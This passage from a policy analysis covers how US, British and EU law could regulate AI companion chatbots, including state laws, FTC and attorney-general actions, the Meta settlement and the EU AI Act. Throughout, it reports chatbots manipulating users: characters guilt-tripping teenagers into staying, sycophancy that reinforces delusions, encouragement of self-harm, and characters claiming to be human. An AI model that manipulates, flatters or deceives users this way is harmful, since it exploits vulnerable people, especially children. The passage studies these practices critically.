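*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts 11 states with chatbot laws by June 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. By then, Hawaii's legislature had sent a bill to the governor and Arizona's governor had vetoed one, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Other counts differ because some states, such as Maine and Utah, have narrower disclosure laws.

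Both Republican and Democratic states have passed the new laws, which have much in common. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists disclosure, limits on sexual content, crisis measures and bans on simulating romance with children. The laws differ in details that engineers have to build, such as how often a reminder appears. Many are not yet in effect. Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and a table by WashU Law gives July 1, 2027, for Idaho's and Nebraska's.

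The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) notes that many companies will have to comply with the California, Oregon and Washington laws at once. The Oregon and Washington laws add limits on engagement techniques and more detailed safety duties. If a company finds it too expensive to run a different chatbot for each state, it may apply the strictest rule everywhere, in which case a Washington limit would also protect children in other states, such as Texas.

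The best-known federal proposal is the GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-Verification and Responsible Dialogue Act), introduced in October 2025. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human and would ban AI companions for minors. The ban makes it closer to the bill Newsom vetoed than to SB 243. In spring 2026, IAPP still described federal chatbot restrictions as proposals.

Congress could also pass a federal law that preempts, or overrides, state chatbot laws. It had not done so by April 2026, according to Intelligibberish (2026), a website that tracks AI regulation. The White House's National Policy Framework was only a recommendation, and the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force had not yet sued over any state AI law. The effect on companion chatbots would depend largely on whether a federal law set a minimum that states could exceed or a single standard that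 replaced theirs. A single standard that required only disclosure would override Washington's limit on manipulation.

### The gap in Britain's Online Safety Act

Ofcom has explained that Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services according to how they work, so a standalone companion chatbot that only writes its own replies can fall outside it. Ofcom investigated X over sexualized images made with Grok but could not investigate the separate Grok service in the same way, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

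DSIT says that the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most often, so the gap is smaller than campaigners sometimes imply. The Act applies to services on which users share content, so it probably covers a companion app whose users publish characters for one another. An app that offers only its own characters is more likely to fall outside it. Even where the Act applies, its duties mostly concern illegal content and material such as instructions for self-harm, so they offer little protection against a character that pleads with a child to stay.

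Parliament gave ministers two new powers on April 29, 2026, and both are in force. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit serious offences. It defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, so it does not have to define companionship. Ministers could use this power to make a companion company assess and reduce the risk that its characters encourage suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain. The power does not cover retention messages, because they are lawful.

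The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) goes beyond illegal content and lets ministers prevent or restrict children's access to specified internet services, or to particular features of them, to protect children from harm. The restrictions can include a daily time limit or a ban at certain hours. Ministers could use the Act to require breaks or to keep minors away from sexual role-play. To ban retention messages, they would have to treat a character's habit of resisting goodbyes as a "feature" of the service. That reading seems defensible if the company can train the habit into or out of the model, but a company would probably contest it.

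Neither power forces ministers to act on companion chatbots by a particular date. The Crime and Policing Act requires only a progress report by December 31, 2026, unless ministers lay draft regulations before Parliament first. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act sets a deadline for its "first regulations", but ministers can meet it with rules on social media. As Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) says, the Crime and Policing Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

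### The Lords' attempt to create a crime

The House of Lords wanted more immediate action, and on March 18, 2026, it approved amendments by Baroness Kidron, founder of 5Rights, that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that for adult users the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18 it also covered pornography and the encouragement of suicide, self-injury, eating disorders, serious violence or bullying. Companies would have had to assess the risks before launch, and offenders could have faced up to five years in prison.

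Ministers opposed the amendments in the House of Commons. In a reply on April 14, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Chi Onwurah contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), Home Office minister Sarah Jones argued that regulation would be more effective and proportionate than criminal law, would apply to companies abroad, and would cover image generators and AI toys that were left out of the Lords' wording. The government offered the progress report instead.

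Kidron asked the Lords to insist. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records her complaint that the government had offered her "process, not action" and that its plan would give parents of a child in crisis nowhere to turn. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows that she lost the vote on April 16 by 121 to 115. The Act became law without the offence.

The minister had the better argument about method. A language model can produce a forbidden sentence despite sensible precautions, and the threat of prison might drive careful developers out of the market while anonymous ones ignored it. But Kidron was right that the alternative, regulations that ministers can make, would leave families without a remedy. Ofcom could fine a company under them, but a family that wanted compensation would have to rely on other laws.

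### What British ministers have announced

The June statement set out two rules on sexual content. Companies whose chatbots exist mainly to provide sexual relationships must keep out everyone under 18. Other chatbots can remain open to children, but users must prove they are adults before turning on features for sexually explicit interaction.

CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) reports criticism that these rules may miss general companion apps, where users build intimate characters themselves and become dependent on them. CMS also warns that bans can move children to worse products. After Character.AI barred minors in 2025, small developers set up replacements and advertised them to the displaced teenagers on social media. That risk is a serious objection to banning all companion chat, but a weaker one to banning sexual role-play, because a regulator can more easily tolerate some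 evasion than approve sexual role-play for children.

In July, DSIT added that chatbots must introduce regular breaks for everyone under 18. It has not decided how long or frequent the breaks will be and plans to consult its panel of scientific experts. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt. DSIT appears to mean real interruptions, which would go further than California's reminders. The evidence for either is weak, as the trials of loneliness showed.

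The breaks also make it harder to keep the promise that general-purpose chatbots will not be age-gated. A company cannot give breaks only to minors unless it knows which users are minors. It must either estimate every user's age or interrupt everyone who has not proved to be an adult, and the second choice would push many adults to verify their age to avoid the interruptions.

Of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the consultation, 59% wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations. Breaks address this indirectly, but the Department for Education's product safety standards for AI in schools offer a more direct model. According to CMS, they warn suppliers against "designing interactions to prolong use" and against phrases such as "No one else will understand". The standards are for educational products, but ministers could adapt the wording for companions.

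On December 8, 2026, the government opened a consultation on using the Crime and Policing Act power. The government is asking which AI services the Online Safety Act should cover and what their providers should have to do about illegal content. Ofcom could then fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The consultation closes on January 26, 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations before Parliament later that year.

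| British measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Online Safety Act duties for chatbots that search the web or let users share content | In force |
| Power to extend duties on illegal content to all AI services | In force, but no regulations yet |
| Power to restrict children's access to services and features | In force, but no chatbot regulations yet |
| No sexualized chatbots for under-18s | Announced in June |
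| Mandatory breaks for under-18s | Announced in July, details undecided |
| Action on harmful mental health advice | Announced in July, options still open |
| Criminal offence of supplying an unsafe chatbot | Rejected in April |

### Objections to naming chatbots in a statute

Companies complain that they can't tell whether these laws apply to them. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a customer service bot that a person uses repeatedly, which might count as sustaining a relationship. SB 243 excludes that bot, provided it does nothing else, but the exclusions don't settle the matter for the maker of a language tutor that remembers a pupil's hobbies. A law has to be somewhat vague to cover general assistants, which children use far more than companion apps. A legislature can limit the harm from this vagueness by attaching only light duties to the broad definition and reserving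 heavier ones, such as age checks, for services that offer sexual or romantic characters.

Age checks are harder to defend when they protect children from something mild. It would not be worth making millions of adults prove their age so that teenagers see a break notice. If a duty would place almost no burden on adults, such as a ban on chatbots making users feel guilty for leaving, a legislature can apply it to everyone and avoid age checks. The main reason to limit such a ban to minors is constitutional, because American courts are more willing to accept restrictions that protect children.

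Rules about a fast-changing product also go out of date. A definition written for typed conversations may work badly for a voice in an earpiece, and a three-hour interval chosen in 2025 may look arbitrary once researchers have tested it. Britain therefore lets ministers set the details by regulation, which Parliament can approve much faster than a new Act. But leaving the details until later also delays protection. More than seven months after Parliament granted the powers, no British child has any new protection from a companion chatbot, while California's imperfect law has applied for almost a year.

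Regulations will not achieve much without enforcement. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) inquiry, noted in November that Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties began. Bringing more chatbots under the Act may therefore change less than ministers hope.

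A legislature could combine the two approaches by putting the prohibition and its start date in the statute and leaving the testing details to a regulator. For retention messages, the statute would forbid a chatbot from pressing a minor to stay in a conversation, and the regulator would set the test conversations and the pass mark and revise them as models change. The prohibition would apply from its start date even if the regulator had not finished the test.

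## Enforcing consumer protection law against dark patterns

Most states have no rule like Washington's on manipulative chatbots, but their attorneys general can still sue companion companies under general consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission Act has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938, and every state has a similar statute, though some are stronger on deception than on unfairness. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal law, and state attorneys general enforce the state statutes.

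### Deception and unfairness

A practice is deceptive if a company's claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to her decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead or that anyone was fooled. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group, such as children, by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A company must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it.

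A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to customers or competition do not outweigh. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994. The FTC's 1980 guidance says that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, but that emotional distress alone ordinarily is not. The second point is a serious obstacle to using the test against companion chatbots.

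Neither test mentions dark patterns, and no federal statute bans them in general. California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface that substantially subverts or impairs a user's choice, but the definition matters only for consent, which does not count if a company obtains it through a dark pattern. A government lawyer who challenges a retention message as a dark pattern therefore still has to show that it is deceptive or unfair.

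| Practice | Deception | Unfairness | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character begs a teenager not to leave | Weak if she knows that software cannot be lonely, stronger for a young child | Possible, if the agency can prove an injury such as lost sleep | Unfairness |
| The app blurs an intimate reply until the user pays | Strong if no reply exists or the app hides the subscription terms | Strong if children can spend a parent's money without permission | Usually deception |
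| The company advertises the app as "safe for teens" | Strong if its own tests showed otherwise, or if it had none | Rarely needed | Deception |

The FTC has brought a case that resembles the last two rows. In 2024 it accused NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of sending users fake messages that seemed to come from friends and then charging up to $9.99 a week to reveal who had sent them. It also accused the company of falsely claiming that AI moderation filtered out bullying. NGL paid $5 million and agreed to stop offering the app to under-18s. A companion app that advertises a confession its model has not yet written would be doing much the same. If the reply does exist and the price is clear, an adult who pays gets what the app offered, and neither test fits well.

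Retention messages are harder to bring within either test. Suppose teenagers say goodbye to an app's characters a million times a night, 37% of the replies are manipulative, and each manipulative reply keeps a teenager on the app for one extra minute. Together the teenagers would lose about 6,200 hours a night. A court might call that a small harm to many people, or it might decide that a free minute of conversation is no injury. Proof that teenagers were losing sleep would be much more persuasive.

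The company will also say that a user can avoid the harm by closing the app. In the farewell study, most people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave, though nothing physically kept them there. Under the 1980 guidance, a seller can exercise undue influence over highly susceptible customers, and a lonely 13-year-old fits that description better than the average adult. The agency should have the least trouble with the last part of the test, because a plea to stay has almost no benefit to weigh against the harm.

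### From an FTC inquiry to an order

The FTC's first step on companion chatbots was a study. Section 6(b) of its statute lets it order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The companies had to explain how they make decisions about sexual content and provide statistics on sexually themed output directed at underage users, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak said in a statement published by the FTC that the agency also wanted information on age restrictions, parental controls and how developers test for harm. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) begins with the death of Adam Raine, whose parents had sued OpenAI the month before.

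Nine months later, the report on the study had still not been published. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said it could give legislators evidence in a debate that relies on anecdotes and would inform the agency's enforcement strategy (Miller and Swift, 2026, *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says*).

A civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena, is a more serious step because the FTC uses it to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026) first reported in the Axios article *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News for *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations.

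Each FTC demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies promised with what they knew, as it would in a deception case. OpenAI told Stanciuc that it would "engage constructively" with the agency (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). Axios's source said that the FTC planned to compel top AI executives to testify about their products. However, the probe followed a series of incidents involving autonomous agents, so it could end without addressing how chatbots treat lonely users.

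If the FTC finds a violation, it can sue or negotiate a consent order. In a consent order, the company accepts conditions, often for 20 years, without admitting that it broke the law. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. But once an order is in place, each breach can cost the company more than $50,000, so an order against retention messages would deter it much more than the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

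The FTC does not appear to have issued any order on how companion AI treats its users. Its orders on AI products have mostly dealt with advertising. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) gives the examples of DoNotPay, which promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional, and Workado, which exaggerated how accurately its software detected AI-written text.

### The state lawsuits

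State attorneys general can usually seek penalties for a first violation, so they have more to gain than the FTC from going to court early. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies in January 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. He accused the company of presenting Character.AI as harmless entertainment while its characters encouraged children to harm themselves and manipulated them into revealing private thoughts. Several other states also found potential consumer protection and privacy violations in an investigation, according to the Illinois Attorney General.

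On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint describes ChatGPT as a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The state also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Consumer protection law is often more useful for this purpose than the alter ego argument in *Garcia*, because executives who took part in a deception can be liable for their own conduct. This could matter a great deal when a small companion company has no money to pay a judgment.

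On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own states' courts. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) describes the suits as extending the states' scrutiny of social media to AI. The eight states share the same lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

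The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They say the company gave a false impression of safety through its largely abandoned nonprofit status, an unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for its app. They also dispute that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable". The age ratings look like the strongest of these examples, because a parent can rely on a rating when deciding whether to let a child use an app, while courts often dismiss words such as "trustworthy" as ordinary sales talk.

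The allegations about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, concern the product's behavior. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to gain users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. This argument resembles the case against a companion that pleads with its user. But if the states won only on the safety claims, OpenAI could comply by changing its advertising, and ChatGPT could keep flattering users.

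OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, citing parental controls, break reminders and models adapted to a user's age. It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August. The company asked for policies that apply to the whole industry and conceded that no system can be perfect. Even a careful developer will have some failures, so that concession is a reasonable answer to the charge that ChatGPT sometimes behaves badly, but it is a weaker answer to a deception claim, because a company that knows its safeguards sometimes fail should not tell parents otherwise.

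### Changing the label and keeping the behavior

The main weakness of a deception claim is that the company can often end the deception without changing how its product behaves. A companion app could delete "safe for teens" from its advertising and add a notice that its characters may urge users to stay. Its claims would then be accurate, and the characters could keep urging users to stay. The company might still owe penalties for the old claims, but an order based only on deception would give the agency little control over what the characters write.

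Companies already rely on disclaimers. When the FTC sent its 2025 orders, Character.AI told Fortune (2025) that it had "prominent disclaimers in every chat" saying that characters were not real people. These disclaimers make it harder to argue that users were misled, but users can know that a character is software and still feel guilty about leaving it.

The FTC's own proposal on AI has the same gap. On July 1, 2026, it published a draft policy under which developers probably deceive customers if they "steer" a model toward objectives that users do not expect. The draft concerns accuracy, but its reasoning could also cover a companion presented as a friend while its training favors longer sessions. A developer could avoid liability by clearly disclosing that objective. Techdirt objects that the FTC has not identified a single deceived customer and that the First Amendment protects developers'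 choices about what their models write. This objection is stronger when the steering is a political or religious slant than when it is a hidden commercial purpose.

An honest disclosure can still help. If an app's advertising said that its characters pressure children to stay, few parents would install it, so the company might stop the practice to keep its customers. But this only works if parents see the disclosure, and many don't know which chatbots their children use.

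Unfairness law can restrict a company's conduct itself, because an injury can continue after the company discloses its cause. In its 2022 case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, the FTC argued that leaving live voice and text chat on by default was unfair because it exposed children and teenagers to harassment by strangers. The order required Epic to keep those features off for minors unless a parent, or in some cases the teenager, chose to turn them on, so Epic could not comply just by warning users about strangers.

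An unfairness claim against what a character says is riskier than a deception claim. A deception claim can rely on the First Amendment's exception for misleading commercial speech, but an unfairness claim against a plea that misleads nobody cannot. The agency would do better to target practices than individual statements. For example, it could challenge the use of stored confidences to keep a child online, or training that rewards the model for longer sessions.

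The FTC also has political reasons to be careful. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and *The Washington Post* accused it of trying to become a "great national nanny". Congress responded in 1980 by barring the agency from basing such a rule on unfairness. States have more room to act. The highest court in Massachusetts has allowed that state's unfairness claim over Instagram's design to proceed despite Section 230.

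### What an order can require of a design

The largest consumer protection settlement over a digital product's design came in August 2026. State attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, alleging that features of Instagram and Facebook caused compulsive use among children and that the company had misled the public about the risks. The case went to trial on August 18, and the parties settled eight days later. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and that Texas reached a separate settlement of more than $1 billion.

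According to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment, which gave Meta six months to change its products, the same day. Meta had been free to reverse its own safety measures, but it could now be in contempt of court if it drops the changes it agreed to.

The first column of the table draws on the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The second column extrapolates to companion apps.

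| What Meta agreed to do | What a similar order could require of a companion app |
|---|---|
| Limit under-18s to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit | A default limit on children's daily conversation |
| Send under-18s no notifications at night or during school hours, by default | No messages from absent characters at those times |
| Hide like counts from under-18s by default | Hide scores that rate a child's closeness to a character |
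| Distinguish under-13s, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy within a year | The same, before opening sexual role-play to adults |
| Answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours | A deadline for reviewing reported characters |
| Give an independent auditor access to staff, systems and raw data | Let an auditor measure how characters reply to goodbyes |
| Make no misleading statements about safety features | No "safe for teens" claim without supporting tests |

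The last item is a conventional remedy for deception, but the others control the product itself, and at least one goes further than a legislature might be able to. Meta accepted a limit on like counts similar to the California rule that the Ninth Circuit blocked. Zweifel-Keegan similarly argues in *A view from DC* that the agreement as a whole achieves a framework that lawmakers had long wanted but could not require.

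States obtained these terms because Meta faced a jury and very large penalties. The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion, though about $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable obligations. A companion company might instead close if it has few assets, or fight if it has a good constitutional defense. A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. TikTok reached its own agreement with Alabama in September, paying at least $100 million and accepting usage limits and age verification, according to Law360's *TikTok To Pay At Least $100M, Curb Teen Use In Alabama Deal*.

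The Meta terms would be an incomplete model for companions. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the terms leave infinite scroll untouched, and Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which represents families suing OpenAI, said they rely too much on parents. If an order against a companion company copied them closely, a character could still beg a child to stay during its permitted two hours a day. The states should instead require the company to stop training characters to resist goodbyes and have the auditor test whether the characters still do so.

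They should also publish that result. The Meta settlement apparently requires the states to keep the audit reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, so parents will probably not see the data. The auditor can report concerns directly to the states. Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

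### The UK's power over unfair commercial practices

The British equivalent is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide without going to court that a company has broken consumer law. It can order the company to change its conduct and fine it up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

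The Act bans misleading practices, which would cover a false "safe for teens" label, and aggressive ones, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence. A character that exploits a user's attachment to pressure her fits undue influence rather well. The CMA can also judge a practice by its likely effect on an average member of a vulnerable group, such as children.

However, the practice must generally be likely to change a "transactional decision", such as whether to buy a product or cancel a contract. If a character begs a user not to cancel her subscription, the CMA would have a good case. If it begs her to stay for another minute on a free app, the company could argue that she has made no such decision. The CMA does not appear to have tested either argument against a companion app.

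## Using European Union law

The European Union has no law in force that names companion chatbots. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), in a briefing for the European Parliament, note that general laws may apply to them: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. Consumer law and product liability law may apply too. Regulators appear to have used only the GDPR against the maker of a companion chatbot.

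EU legislation takes two main forms. A regulation binds companies directly in all 27 member states, while a directive requires each state to write certain rules into its own law.

| Law | What it could limit on a companion app | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The collection and use of personal data, especially children's | Italy fined Replika's maker in 2025 |
| AI Act | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm, and chatbots that pass as human | No known case against a companion |
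| Digital Services Act | Addictive design on platforms where users share content | A preliminary finding against TikTok |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | False claims and undue pressure on customers | No known case about how a companion talks |
| New Product Liability Directive | Nothing in advance, but the maker must pay for injuries | Too new |
| Digital Fairness Act and KIDS Act | Manipulative design, and emotional dependency in children | Proposals only |

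### Italy's case against Replika

Replika is a companion app from the American company Luka Inc. Each user creates a character that acts as a friend, partner or mentor. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika to suspend its service in Italy because of the risks to children (Insurance Journal, 2025). Luka had no office in the EU, so any member state's regulator could act against it. A company with a European headquarters deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it is based.

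Luka said that minors could not use Replika, but until February 2, 2023, it did not check users' ages at registration or later. It also had not identified a legal basis for using people's data. According to datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros*, Luka's privacy policy also fell short in several respects.

The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025. The company had introduced an age check by then, but the regulator's technical tests found several deficiencies in it. The Garante also ordered Luka to bring its use of data into line with the GDPR, according to *AI*, a notice from the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection regulators. The company therefore had to settle its legal basis for using data, correct what it told users and improve its age checks, but the order did not cover how Replika's characters talk.

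The Garante reserved the right to open a separate case on Luka's legal basis for using data throughout the life of its language model, including training. That case could affect the characters' behavior more than the fine did. A company barred from training on users' intimate conversations would lose one way to teach a model which replies keep people talking.

Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023. Many adults were distressed, and some described the change as losing a partner. Luka restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before February. It is unclear how much the Italian order contributed to the removal, but the episode shows that a sudden change can hurt users who are already attached. Regulators limiting a companion's behavior should usually give the company time to phase in the change, except where children are in danger.

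### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. A retention message could fall under its ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques or its ban on exploiting a person's vulnerability. A regulator can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000.

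Suppose a character tells a 14-year-old every night for months that it will be all alone if she goes to bed. The table lists what a regulator would have to show.

| Element | Which ban requires it | Does the nightly plea meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Manipulation | Probably, because the plea uses guilt to weaken a decision she has already made |
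| Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Exploitation | Yes, because of her age. A lonely adult might not qualify |
| The aim or the effect of materially distorting behavior | Both | Arguably, though adults in the Harvard experiments stayed only a little longer |
| An appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision she would not otherwise have made | Manipulation | Arguably, if she stays only because she feels guilty |
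| Significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely | Both | Doubtful without evidence of something like lost sleep or anxiety |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on these bans in 2025. According to the guidelines, a system can use manipulative techniques without anyone intending it to, because a model can learn them from its training data or from the feedback developers use to improve it. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they make it harder for a company to defend itself by saying it never meant its characters to manipulate anyone. They also warn that a system that simulates human emotion can foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long they use it.

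Harm is the hardest element to prove. Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate, so the regulator could consider months of pleas together. It would still need evidence that the pleas are likely to seriously harm a child, which the existing trials do not provide.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that nobody designed Article 5 with human-chatbot relationships in mind. The European consumer organization BEUC refers to the Act's "feeble safeguards" in *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026). According to Smith (2026), in *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, the Commission reviewed Article 5 in May 2026 and concluded that it needed no amendment yet, but marked self-help therapy chatbots for monitoring.

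Article 5 is better suited to more serious conduct, such as a character that urges a depressed child to hurt herself. A regulator that used it against a companion's ordinary plea for a user to stay would probably fail to prove the required harm.

### Telling users they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. The EU's amendments that summer postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

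The company must tell the user clearly that the chatbot is software, at the latest when she first interacts with it. It does not have to remind her every few hours, as it would under New York's law. A company might argue that its companion is so obviously software that it needs no notice. That argument is weaker for an app meant for children, because under the preamble companies should take users' age into account.

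A character that insists it is human is a harder case. The company could point to a label above the conversation, and a regulator could reply that a design does not inform people if the character contradicts the label. The regulator has the better argument when a user sincerely asks the character whether it is human. But Article 50 does not stop a character from admitting that it is software and then pleading with the user to stay.

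### TikTok and the Digital Services Act

The European Commission's action against TikTok is the closest European parallel to a case over retention messages. In February 2026 the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists the features as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the video recommendation system. The finding was still preliminary in late September, so TikTok could reply to the allegations or offer changes before the Commission made a final decision. That decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

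The Commission also criticized TikTok's screen-time tools because users can easily dismiss them. A companion app's break notice has the same weakness. If the Commission confirms its finding, companies will find it harder to argue that an optional reminder is enough when their product discourages people from leaving.

A standalone companion may be outside the Act altogether. The Act's duties to protect children apply to online platforms, which store what users provide and spread it to the public at their request. A chatbot that writes private replies does not fit that description. An app whose users publish characters for one another is probably a platform for those characters, but it's less clear whether the platform duties cover the model's replies in a private conversation. This resembles the gap in Britain's Online Safety Act.

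A service's duties also depend on its size. Only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must carry out the kind of risk assessment at issue in TikTok's case. Smaller platforms have a general duty to keep minors safe, but Galissaire notes that the Act exempts micro and small enterprises from it. Many companion apps are likely to qualify for this exemption. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the Act's scope and enforcement are too weak to prevent harmful design, and that new consumer law should fill the gap.

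### Pressure as an unfair commercial practice

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already applies to companion companies, including foreign ones that target European consumers. It bans misleading and aggressive practices, and national consumer authorities enforce it. The British consumer statute of 2024 also bans such practices.

British regulators might have trouble showing that a plea to stay on a free app affects a "transactional decision". This is easier for European regulators because the Commission reads the term to include continuing to use a service, so the girl's decision to stay for another minute would count. An authority would still have to show that the character exploited its hold over her in a way that significantly limited her freedom to choose. This route seems a better fit than Article 5 of the AI Act, because the authority would not have to prove significant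 harm.

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed to replace the directive with the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would apply in every member state without national legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the act would write the broad reading of "transactional decision" into law.

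Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would cover every trader with an online interface, including providers of standalone chatbots, which the Digital Services Act might not cover. A breach would automatically count as unfair. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread breaches, and it could add designs to a blacklist without new legislation. If it blacklisted resistance to a user's goodbye, companies would know what to remove.

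The proposal would also treat consumers as vulnerable if a "specific misfortune or circumstance" is grave enough to impair their judgment. A recently widowed man who talks to an AI companion every night could fit that wording more easily than the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities.

The Act would also regulate addictive design, a term that has never before appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that users would be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling. A companion app might then need a setting that stops its characters from pleading with users who say goodbye. This would help an adult who finds the pleas annoying, but a user who feels responsible for the character's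 happiness is unlikely to use it.

ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects that "addictive design" is a made-up category. It says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The objection has some force against a cap on session length, which the trials of chatbot use do not clearly support. It is much weaker against a ban on retention messages, because a regulator can call a message manipulative if it overrides a user's decision to leave, without showing that anyone is addicted.

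None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the Act enters into force. Companion companies will probably not have to comply before 2028.

### The first proposal to name AI companions

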